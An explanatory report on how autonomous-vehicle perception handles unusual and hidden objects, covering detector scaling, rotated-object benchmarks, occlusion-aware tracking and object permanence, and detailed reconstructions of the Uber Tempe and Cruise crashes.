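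The drop in performance from COCO to KITTI partly reflects the datasets' different classes, not just unfamiliarity. COCO labels a person and a bicycle separately, where KITTI labels a single cyclist. YOLO11-Nano did better on KITTI than on COCO, which suggests that KITTI is easier in some respects.

Fine-tuning helped greatly, but much less on images unlike those in the new training data. The researchers made degraded copies of KITTI images, with changes such as blur, noise and altered brightness. Fine-tuning for 100 passes through the training data raised YOLO11-L's score by 24.9 points on clean images, but by only 3.7 on the second degraded set, from 44.9 to 48.6. RT-DETR-L's gain shrank from 44.8 points to 19.3. Degraded images are only an analogy for unusual shapes, but much of what the detectors learned from more traffic data applied only to images like the ones they had trained on.

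### People and models on unusual poses

Recognising a tipped-over object is a good test of whether a large model has learned what things look like from all sides. Ollikka and colleagues rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object, both upright and in unusual rotations. People and vision models chose between two names for each of 147 images, so guessing would get 50% right.

| Who or what answered | Correct on rotated objects |
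|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% |
| SigLIP, an image-text model | 84.0% |
| SWAG, the best image-only network | 70.1% |
| Average of five image-only networks | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45.8% |

The image-only networks were almost perfect on upright objects. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images, still lost 30 points when the objects were turned over, so a very large number of images was not enough by itself. The image-text model SigLIP did much better. Vision-language models also have the advantage of reading both names before answering, as people do, but the Claude models had it too and did worse than SWAG.

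The choice of images was somewhat unfair to the networks, because the researchers picked 45 of the 96 rotated images that another network, EfficientNet, had misnamed. On the other 51, the image-only networks averaged 80%, still well below people. The objects also had no background. On a real road, the surroundings of an overturned truck, such as the road surface and other vehicles, might help a model recognise it.

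The networks also made different mistakes from people. They labelled a stretcher a matchstick, presumably because its legs look like matchsticks, while people who saw it for 40 milliseconds mostly recognised it from its overall structure. Different networks tended to fail on the same images, so two camera networks in one car might misidentify the same overturned truck.

Gemini already matched people on unusual poses in 2024, so not all large models had this weakness. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) tested related skills. Leading models of that year matched people at judging sizes in a still picture, but scored at most 70% when they had to combine several views, compared with over 90% for people. Newer models have improved at combining views. On one of the hardest 3D tasks in *MultiView-Bench* (2026), GPT-4o was right 2% of the time, GPT-5 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol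 63%. Sol scored 18% when given only a single view.

GPT-4o's successors would therefore probably beat its 84.8% on rotated objects, though neither newer test measures this. Recognising an object from an odd angle is different from knowing which way it faces. *PoseBench* (2026) notes that common training methods for image models rarely teach pose, and that many encourage the model to ignore it. Ignoring pose may help a model name an overturned truck, but a planner also needs to know which way the truck is lying across the road.

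### Sums and products

The best argument for scale is that it lets a detector interpolate between similar objects it has seen, rather than extrapolate to unfamiliar ones. A shape unlike anything in one million miles of training data can have hundreds of similar examples in 200 million miles. STELLAR's loss was still falling at 51 million examples, and extra images raised scores for rare classes. Gemini models recognised rotated objects as well as people did, which is evidence against the claim, made a few years ago, that networks could not do this.

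The best argument against relying on scale is that combinations of rare features are much rarer than each feature alone. Suppose 1% of bicycles carry a load that covers the frame, and 5% are more than half hidden behind something. If the two are independent, one bicycle in 2,000 has both. The expected number among the 620 cyclists in the Waymo lidar data would be about 0.3. A fleet that recorded 10,000 times as many cyclists would have about 3,100. But 20 kinds of load, 20 kinds of obstacle and eight directions of view make 3,200 combinations, so there would be about one example of each on average. Adding trailers or snow would multiply the number of combinations again.

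The two sides disagree about whether the detector can learn loads, obstacles and directions separately or has to learn every combination. Separately, there are 20 + 20 + 8 = 48 things to learn, with plenty of examples of each, compared with 20 × 20 × 8 = 3,200 combinations.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether models can apply what they learn from added training data to new cases. When Kortylewski and colleagues pasted artificial obstacles onto training pictures, a standard network became much better at classifying vehicles behind real obstacles, so it had learned something about obstacles in general. But training on strange poses of 30 objects did not help Alcorn and colleagues' classifier much with other objects of the same classes, and RecGen needed training on object parts before it could complete them well.

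I find the case for scale stronger for a rare shape in full view, where each new example shows the whole object, than for the loaded and half-hidden bicycle. The load changes which parts of the bicycle are visible and the obstacle hides some of the rest, so what the detector learned from loaded bicycles and from half-hidden ones may not apply to the combination. The most useful evidence would be a scaling curve for such objects, but Li and colleagues' curves show the loss for the whole dataset, which these bicycles barely affect.

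### Speed and position

A model that recognises every strange object may still be too slow to use in a car. Sensors on Waymo's cars record ten frames a second in these datasets, so a detector must process each frame within 100 milliseconds to keep up. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in that time. In Ollikka and colleagues' test, people with unlimited time took two seconds on average to choose an object's name, and the car would travel 28 m in that time. The car would also keep moving while a vision-language model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

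Smaller models are faster, and they can learn from larger ones. Li and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter model to reproduce the output of their best model, then fine-tuned it on human labels. It scored 4.7% higher than the same model trained on human labels alone. That result covers common classes. The small model has a twentieth of the large one's parameters, so it may retain the ability to recognise cars but not cargo bicycles.

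Imprecise position is a separate limit that a faster computer would not remove. "A cyclist with boxes, ahead on the right" is a correct description, but the planner also needs her distance, such as 12 m or 20 m, and how far the boxes stick out. Low image resolution can make this worse. The Gemini-based model in Waymo's test received all eight camera images combined into one image of 768 by 768 pixels. If the camera images were arranged in a three-by-three grid and each covered about 50°, a pedestrian 50 m away would be about ten pixels tall and three wide.

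Ma and colleagues' late fusion showed that a camera model can correct the label on a box that lidar has placed well. A large image-text model could correct labels in the same way on the road if it were fast enough, with lidar or occupancy prediction supplying the position.

Speed hardly matters when a model runs offline. A model that takes ten seconds per image can still search recorded drives for loaded bicycles, as Waymo does with Gemini for other rare objects. People can then draw bounding boxes around the bicycles to train a fast detector.

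## Tracking objects as they pass in and out of view

A detector that misses a half-hidden cyclist in one frame may detect her in the next, a tenth of a second later, if she has moved further into view. The tracker combines detections across frames, so the car can still use information from a clear frame when the next one is poor.

### From detections to a track

The tracker that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) present in *Immortal Tracker* follows the usual steps. Besides position and velocity, each track stores the object's size and heading. With every new frame, the tracker does four things:

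1. It predicts where each tracked object should be now by moving its box along at the last estimated velocity.
2. It matches predicted boxes to new detections, choosing the pairs with the most overlap (IoU) in total and rejecting pairs that barely overlap.
3. It updates each matched track with its detection and starts a new track for each unmatched detection.
4. It keeps or drops each track that has no new detection. Most trackers wait a few frames, typically fewer than five, and then drop it.

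The update step uses a Kalman filter, which weighs the prediction against the detection by how uncertain each of them is. For a single coordinate,

new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction), with K = P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the detection's error. If the tracker predicts a car at 20.0 m, the detector puts it at 20.6 m and both are equally uncertain, K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 20.3 m. P grows with each frame that brings no detection. After a long gap K is close to 1, and the tracker relies almost entirely on the new detection.

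Suppose a van covers the front 2 m of a car 4.5 m long, and the detector boxes only the rest, which moves the centre of the box back by 1 m. The short box still has an IoU of 2.5/4.5, or 0.56, with the predicted one, so the tracker still matches them. With K at 0.5, the track's centre moves back by only half a metre. But the filter is designed for random errors, and this error is in the same direction in every frame, so after several frames the track would settle on the short box.

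Dropping a track too early causes a different error, called an identity switch. When the object reappears, the tracker treats it as new and has no velocity for it. CenterPoint's tracker made 2,891 identity switches for vehicles on the Waymo validation data, 2,890 of them because it dropped tracks too early. Immortal Tracker, which never drops a track, made 114.

The mismatch rate fell proportionally less for pedestrians than for vehicles. Compared with the rates in a version that dropped tracks after two frames, it fell from 0.94% to 0.26% for pedestrians and from 0.25% to 0.01% for vehicles. Pedestrians' smaller size is probably part of the reason. If the prediction is 1 m off along the length of a 4.5 m car, the IoU is still 0.64, but the same error across the width of a 0.6 m wide pedestrian would leave no overlap between the predicted and actual boxes.

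Immortal Tracker outputs a track only in frames where a detection matches it. It keeps a hidden car's track in memory so that it can re-identify the car later, but a planner that used this output would receive no track for the car while it is hidden.

Other trackers use weaker evidence to follow an object through a gap in clear detections. SimpleTrack, described in *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024), can use a low-confidence detection to continue an existing track. It could therefore keep tracking a cyclist who was clearly detected before passing behind a van, even if the detection confidence fell to 0.2. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) adds a memory of each object's appearance. In examples from its drone videos, four vehicles kept their identities after passing behind a tree, a van, a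 traffic-light board and a toll-station roof, but another that was out of sight for 50 frames got a new identity.

Recent trackers also learn the matching itself. *FutrTrack* (Teye, Maoz and Rottmann, 2025) uses a transformer with camera and lidar features instead of an explicit motion model. On the nuScenes test set, it scores 74.7 in AMOTA, a measure of tracking accuracy averaged over levels of recall. Immortal Tracker scored 66.1 with lidar alone, so the added camera data may account for some of the gain.

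### Why misses come in runs

Suppose a detector finds a partly hidden pedestrian in 60% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it finds her at least once in three frames is

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936,

or about 94%. A track needs at least two detections to establish a velocity, and the chance of two or more in three frames is only 65%.

Missed detections are rarely independent, because the cause of the first is usually still present in the next frame. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes the correlation to slowly changing properties of the object and its surroundings. A parked van stops hiding a cyclist once the car has moved far enough, but a load carried on the bicycle hides the same parts of it for the whole journey.

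Now suppose the detector still finds the pedestrian in 60% of frames on average, but a miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another miss. The chance of missing her in every frame of a sequence is then 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ for n frames, instead of 0.4ⁿ:

| Frames in a row | All missed, independent misses | All missed, persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 15% |
| 14 | 0.0003% | 10% |

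The last row comes from a safety analysis in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025). In its scenario, a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle's track after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. At the same average recall, the probability of this sequence is about one in 370,000 if the misses are independent and one in ten if they persist.

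In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested how such gaps affect driving by replacing the perception part of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with simulated detections that switched on and off. When the car followed another vehicle, detecting that vehicle in more frames prevented more collisions, but only up to about 75% of frames. The length of the gaps mattered much more than the share of frames with a detection. In another test, Apollo detected a pedestrian crossing the road in every frame but sometimes treated her as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate her velocity and did not brake. The researchers modelled this failure on the 2018 crash in Tempe.

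A tracker can allow for persistent misses when it estimates whether an object still exists. If r is the probability that the object exists and m is the probability that the detector would miss it if it did, then after a miss the probability becomes

r′ = rm / (rm + 1 − r),

ignoring false detections. Take a track with r = 0.999 and a detector that misses a visible object 10% of the time. After four misses, a tracker that treats them as independent uses m = 0.1⁴ and lowers r to 9%. If it assumes that each miss after the first had a 90% chance, m is 0.1 × 0.9³, or 0.073, and r stays at 98.6%. The first tracker would probably drop the object and the second would keep it.

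A tracker should discount a missed detection only to the extent that the object may have been hidden. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (Krejčí, Kost and colleagues, 2025) calculates the chance of detecting an object from the other objects that may block the view, allowing for uncertainty about their positions and existence. Suppose r, the probability that a tracked pedestrian exists, is 95%, and the detector finds people in clear view 90% of the time. If she should be in clear view, one miss lowers r to 66%. If there is an 80% chance that a van completely blocks the view, the expected chance of detecting her is only 18%, and the same miss lowers r to 94%. The method covers objects that hide one another, so a car would need another source, such as a map, to account for walls and hedges.

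### Learned object permanence

Babies a few months old already expect a hidden object to go on existing, which psychologists call object permanence. Tokmakov, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Track with Object Permanence*, trained a camera model called PermaTrack to have a similar expectation. It detects and tracks in one network, with a memory that it updates in every frame:

Mₜ = GRU(Mₜ₋₁, Fₜ),

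where Fₜ is the set of features from the current image, Mₜ is the memory, and GRU is a small network that learns what to keep and what to replace. From the memory, the model estimates the centre and size of each object's box, how far the object has moved, and whether it is visible.

Real datasets rarely have labels for hidden objects, so the researchers used simulated videos, in which the position of every object is available. They labelled a hidden object only after it had been visible for two frames, the minimum for estimating a velocity. In one video, a woman walks behind a bus stop and stops there. The images don't show that she has stopped, so the training label assumes she kept walking at her last visible speed. The model therefore learns to predict a position that is sometimes wrong but can be inferred from the images.

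Training with constant-velocity positions for hidden objects worked slightly better than training with their true positions. On simulated videos, the tracking score was 62.4 with labels for visible objects only, 65.9 with true positions for hidden objects, and 67.0 with constant-velocity positions. On real KITTI videos, PermaTrack scored 70.5, compared with 64.4 for a tracker that uses only two frames at a time and was trained on the same mix of real and simulated data. These scores cover only the visible parts of each track, so they show that PermaTrack recovers objects well when they reappear, but not how accurately it locates them while they are hidden.

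Detectors can also use memory before they produce any boxes. BEVFormer combines the current overhead grid with features from earlier grids. StreamPETR carries forward a query for each object, which is a list of numbers representing that object. The completion models described earlier guess a hidden part from a single frame, whereas a temporal detector may have features from a recent frame in which that part was visible. However, *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang et al., 2026) points out that keeping a query still depends largely on recent observations, so the model tends to lose track of a fully hidden object.

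Training on large amounts of video does not reliably teach a model that hidden objects still exist. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict missing parts of videos. In their main test, its predictions stopped favouring the ball still being there within 0.3 seconds. After a further 3,000 training steps on simulated containers, another version of the predictor predicted that a ball would remain in a closed box. The scenes were simple renderings rather than traffic, but the results suggest that a model needs training aimed at object permanence.

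### BeyondSight

BeyondSight adds such training to SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model that uses six cameras. One component carries the queries from the previous frame into the current one without using the new images. A second updates them from the images. A third compares the two versions of each object, keeps the one with the higher confidence and refines it. The planner then receives both visible and hidden objects.

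Papais and colleagues report that mAP for unobservable objects rose from 0 to 0.249, but the baseline that scored 0 had no training labels for hidden objects. With those labels, SparseDrive scored 0.021, so most of the rise remains in a fairer comparison. Adding the component that moves queries forward raised the score to 0.126. Without the labels, the model with this component still scored 0, so it needed both the labels and the component.

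The researchers count an object as "unobservable" if no lidar or radar point falls on it, but BeyondSight uses only cameras, and a distant pedestrian can fall between the lidar's rays and still be visible in the image. The test therefore does not isolate objects hidden from the cameras, although SparseDrive's score of 0.021 suggests that few of the test objects were easy to see.

Some of the ground-truth boxes are also estimates. The extended dataset adds about 396,000 boxes to the original 932,000. Of the added boxes, 266,000 are existing labels that contain no sensor points, which training usually leaves out. Another 11,000 fill gaps between two sightings, and 119,000 extrapolate the paths of objects that never reappear. A forecasting model adapted from SparseDrive produced many of the extrapolated paths, so BeyondSight may share some of that model's biases.

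To check the estimates, Papais and colleagues removed known stretches of tracks and reconstructed them. The average error was 0.14 m for gaps of up to two seconds and 1.11 m for gaps of four to six. They therefore accept a larger position error the longer an object has been hidden:

extra tolerance = αt + βvt + γat²,

where t is the time since the last sighting, v and a are the object's speed and acceleration at that point, and the other values depend on the class. For a pedestrian walking steadily at 1.4 m/s and hidden for four seconds, this adds about 1.9 m. The strictest nuScenes limit of 0.5 m becomes 2.4 m, enough to confuse someone on the pavement with someone in the road.

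Results worsen with time:

| Time hidden | mAP | Hidden objects kept | Predictions that match no hidden object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 0.307 | 62% | 85% |
| 2–4 s | 0.230 | 53% | 89% |
| 4–6 s | 0.219 | 35% | 98% |

The last column depends on how many low-confidence predictions the evaluator counts, and a planner could ignore some of those predictions. Even so, keeping more hidden objects in memory comes with many false predictions.

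The average distance between the model's planned path and the path a human driver took in the recording fell from 0.61 m to 0.54 m. No car drove the planned path, and nobody in the recording could react to it. On 600 samples with hidden objects near the car's path, the error fell from 0.64 m to 0.56 m and the collision rate from 0.163 to 0.08. If those rates are percentages, as in the main results, they correspond to a drop from about 1 sample to 0.5 samples out of 600, too few to establish a safety benefit.

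### The bus that the car remembered

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus was articulated, meaning that a flexible joint connected its front and rear sections. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company filed with the US road-safety regulator, gives the sequence:

1. The bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and the car's software perceived both sections.
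2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section completely blocked the view of the front one.
3. Shortly afterwards, the bus began to slow down.
4. The software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it.
5. The car started braking too late to avoid the bus.

According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the car hit the bus at about 10 mph, slightly damaging its own front fender and injuring nobody. The company reported the collision to the regulator the next day and updated the whole fleet on 25 March. It decided on a voluntary recall on 29 March and filed the recall, which covered 300 driving systems, on 3 April. A software release on 12 January had introduced the fault.

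The error could occur only if the software first detected both sections of the bus, the rear section then completely hid the front one, and the bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds. Cruise says its cars had driven over a million driverless miles with no other collision of this kind, and that its simulations rarely reproduced the error.

This is the reverse of the usual occlusion problem. The rear section was in view directly ahead of the car, and Cruise describes a failure of prediction rather than detection. The system relied on its stored information about the front section instead of correct evidence from the rear one. If the tracker had dropped the front section, it would have treated the rear as an ordinary slowing vehicle, and the car would probably have braked sooner.

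The assumption behind the error was reasonable, because the rear of an articulated bus does follow its front. But Cruise's software used this connection only to infer the rear's motion from the front's. Because the two sections are joined, the front is almost certainly slowing down if the rear is.

PermaTrack's training would reward a similar guess about the front section, because its labels show hidden objects continuing at constant velocity. BeyondSight's benchmark excludes sudden manoeuvres by hidden objects. BeyondSight's fusion step also keeps whichever version of an object has the higher confidence, so a remembered version could still be kept over a less confident observation.

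### Letting a memory fade

A tracker can limit this error by becoming less certain about a hidden part as time passes. Suppose the software remembers the front of the bus moving at 5 m/s, while the sensors measure the rear at 2 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. Because the joint forces both sections to move at about the same speed, the software can combine the two values, giving the memory a weight of

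w = σ²(measured) / (σ²(measured) + σ²(remembered)).

If the remembered speed keeps a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, its weight is 86% and the combined speed is 4.6 m/s, however long ago the front disappeared. Now let the uncertainty grow to allow for unseen braking, with a variance of 0.2² + (1.5t)² after t seconds:

| Time since last sighting | Uncertainty of remembered speed | Weight of memory | Combined speed |
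|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.8 m/s | 29% | 2.9 m/s |
| 1 s | 1.5 m/s | 10% | 2.3 m/s |
| 2 s | 3.0 m/s | 3% | 2.1 m/s |

These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters how fast uncertainty grows. The bus slowed down within a few seconds of its front disappearing, so uncertainty that took ten seconds to build up would have made little difference. A Kalman filter automatically increases its uncertainty fast enough if its settings allow for hard enough braking. BeyondSight does not represent uncertainty in this way. Papais and colleagues increase the tolerance in their scoring with time, but they say the model's queries are not calibrated probabilities and leave uncertainty-aware memory to future work.

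Fading memory works less well when the whole object is hidden, because no visible part can correct the estimate. If a pedestrian walks behind a van at 1.5 m/s, she may stop there or speed up to 3 m/s, so after four seconds she could be anywhere along a 12 m stretch. A planner that treats all 12 m as occupied will stop for people who walked away long ago, while one that considers only the most likely position may hit her if she is elsewhere. The car can instead approach slowly enough to stop if she steps out, without knowing exactly where she is.

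## How uncertain detections led to crashes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road pushing a bicycle. Nothing stood between her and the car, and its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its label for her, and each time it stopped using its earlier record of her movement. In later crashes, Cruise and Waymo cars failed for other reasons. One located a person in the wrong place, two mispredicted the movement of a towed truck, and one could not see a child until the last moment.

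### Tempe, label by label

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from data that Uber supplied. It published the sequence of events in its *Vehicle Automation Report* and again, with more exact speeds, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was in the right-hand lane of a wide, lit street with a speed limit of 45 mph (20 m/s). An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. Herzberg set out from the median on the left, about 116 m from the nearest crosswalk. She crossed the start of two turning lanes and then the left through lane, heading towards the SUV's lane.

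| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
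| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The SUV slowed slightly before the crash only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the right side of the unknown object. Herzberg was walking that way, so 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

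### How the labels controlled the car

Uber's software predicted where an object would go using a typical goal for its class and its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it). When an object's label changed, the software stopped using that history and treated the object as new, even though it was the same person still walking in the same direction.

The dimensions of the road show how much information this discarded. Herzberg was about 3 m from the median when the radar detected her, and the SUV hit her near the middle of its lane, about 12 m from the median. She covered roughly 9 m in 5.6 seconds, a brisk walk of about 1.6 m/s. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, which is 4.1 m wide. An ordinary tracker, which extends an object's path in a straight line, would have predicted that she would reach the SUV's lane about 2.5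 seconds later, before the SUV passed.

The label "other" caused a different error. The software gave objects with this label no goal and assumed they would stay where they were. It considered them possible obstacles only if they were directly in the SUV's path. The SUV therefore did not react to an unknown object in the next lane, even if the object was moving towards it.

Keeping the tracking history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had persisted and the software used Herzberg's earlier positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles there. The usable history was also short, because the label had been stable for only 0.3 seconds in one case and 0.1 seconds in the other. In 0.3 seconds she moved about half a metre sideways, which may have looked like noise.

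A stable "pedestrian" label would probably have led to a better prediction. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict from a pedestrian's observed velocity that she would cross, as long as it kept labelling her a pedestrian.

Once the software recognised the hazard, Uber's rules delayed the response. The company defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. After that second, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, but would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

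Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. This is the trade-off between misses and false alarms described earlier, but with a person as the safeguard. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system under development, but objected to combining it with a design that did not brake once a crash had become unavoidable.

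Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking for when Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

### Why 1.2 seconds was too late

Uber's limits make it possible to calculate how early the software had to act. At 45 mph, the car travels at 20.1 m/s, and braking can only build up by 5 m/s² each second:

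- time to reach full braking = 7 / 5 = 1.4 s
- speed at that point = 20.1 − ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 15.2 m/s
- distance covered so far = 20.1 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6 = 25.9 m
- distance from there to a stop = 15.2² / (2 × 7) = 16.5 m

The total is about 42 m, which a car at 45 mph covers in 2.1 seconds. The SUV therefore had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time under its own limits. At that moment, the software had labelled Herzberg a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the left lane, and it detected the danger only 0.9 seconds later.

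By then the SUV was about 22 m from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. The table shows roughly how fast it would have hit Herzberg if it had started to brake at once:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None for the hazard, as happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| The most the tyres allowed, at full strength immediately | The car stops about 1 m short |

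Removing the one-second delay but keeping the same limits would therefore have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph. The limit on jerk made a larger difference, and Uber raised it to 20 m/s³ after the crash. The last row uses the 0.92 g of braking that the Tempe police calculated for that car and road. Real brakes take a moment to reach full strength, so an impact would still have been likely, though at a much lower speed.

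The car didn't have to stop to avoid Herzberg, since she was walking out of its way. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of her speed and angle. The system began to brake 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo made the system, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a physical test with the same model and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

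### What the NTSB found and what others guessed

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the missing crosswalk and says that Uber's design did not take jaywalking into account. This explains the wrong predictions well, because the software did not give pedestrians a goal of crossing where there was no crosswalk, but it is a less convincing explanation of the labels. In its final report, the NTSB says that the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, and adds that object identification is challenging for any such system. Neither document describes how the location of a crosswalk could have changed what the lidar classifier returned.

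Distance may explain some of the early labels. Herzberg was about 107 m away at the first detection, close to the limit of a lidar with a stated range of "over 100 meters". At that distance, the lidar from the loaded-bicycle example would send about a dozen rays within the outline of a person and a bicycle, and some would pass through the gaps. But the software was still labelling her "other" 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was less than 30 m away and should have returned many more points. The unfamiliar combined outline of a person and a bicycle is a plausible cause of that error, although the NTSB does not make this finding.

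The best-known explanation is that Herzberg's bicycle was carrying bags. A few days after the crash, IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* suggested that a person pushing a bicycle with bags would create an unfamiliar point cloud, but said that any conclusion at that stage was speculative. The NTSB's automation report mentions no load, and the final report's description of the bicycle covers its make, reflectors and damage but does not mention bags.

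Herzberg's position also suggests that a load did not hide her. She was walking east with the bicycle on her left, and the SUV was approaching from the south, on her right, so her body was between the SUV and the bicycle. Bags could have changed the outline that the lidar recorded, but they could not have covered her. The Tempe crash provides almost no evidence about loaded bicycles.

Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*, relayed another early account. The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported that the software detected Herzberg but decided it did not need to react right away. This is partly right, because Uber did deliberately suppress braking. But for the first 4.4 seconds the software predicted no conflict, rather than recognising a danger and postponing its response.

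Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes, to allow for jaywalking, and to brake in an emergency without a delay, even if only to soften an impact. It then ran a version from September 2018 on the sensor data from the crash. The NTSB reports Uber's claim that the new software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Uber's engineers had studied this crash closely before the test, so the result is weak evidence about how the software would handle a different unfamiliar outline. Because the new version included other changes too, the test does not show which change corrected the label.

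The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She was distracted by a television programme she was streaming on her phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

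### A person in the wrong place

Cruise had another crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, about six months after one of its cars hit the bus. The car correctly detected a pedestrian and tracked her for more than 30 seconds as she walked to a junction and crossed in front of the car against the signal. She stopped in the next lane, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then pulled forward with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

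Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, analysed the car's data, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the analysis with California's utilities regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined its separate timelines into one. The main events, in seconds before or after the Cruise car touched her, were these:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian. The Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
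| 2.0 s before | The car loses her track, and then labels and tracks her only intermittently |
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the car's lane, 6.55 m ahead |
| 0.3 s before | The software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0.25 s before | The car starts to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
| Contact | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s after | The car stops |
| 1.83 s after | The car starts to pull over |
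| 8.8 s after | The car comes to rest |

The Cruise car braked because it detected occupied space in front of it, not because it was tracking a pedestrian. Uber's software largely ignored an unknown object until it was in the car's path, whereas Cruise's treated one as a possible person. That rule made the car brake, but too late to slow it by more than half a mile per hour before contact.

The car dragged the pedestrian because of a later error, in which the software misjudged her position. After a collision, the software chose its response partly by where on the car the impact had occurred, which it inferred from the objects it had been tracking just before. By then the pedestrian was so close and so low that the car's own body blocked most of the lidar's view of her, leaving only one raised leg visible, bent up and out towards the next lane. The track therefore did not match her actual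 position, and the software placed her at the side of the car. It was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas after a frontal impact it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

This is an extreme case of partial occlusion, in which the car itself blocked the view. A completion model like those described earlier could in principle have inferred a body from the leg, although models trained on upright pedestrians would have had few examples of this pose. The left-side wide-angle camera provided better evidence, showing her feet and lower legs from the collision until the car stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but did not label or track them.

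According to Exponent, the wrong position contributed to the dragging, but the missing label did not, because after a collision the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. A mapping error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the lane as a place to stop. The car finally stopped because her resistance to its motion made its wheels turn at different speeds, not because it had detected her.

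Cruise recalled the software. In its filing, Cruise says that the software could respond wrongly after a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path.

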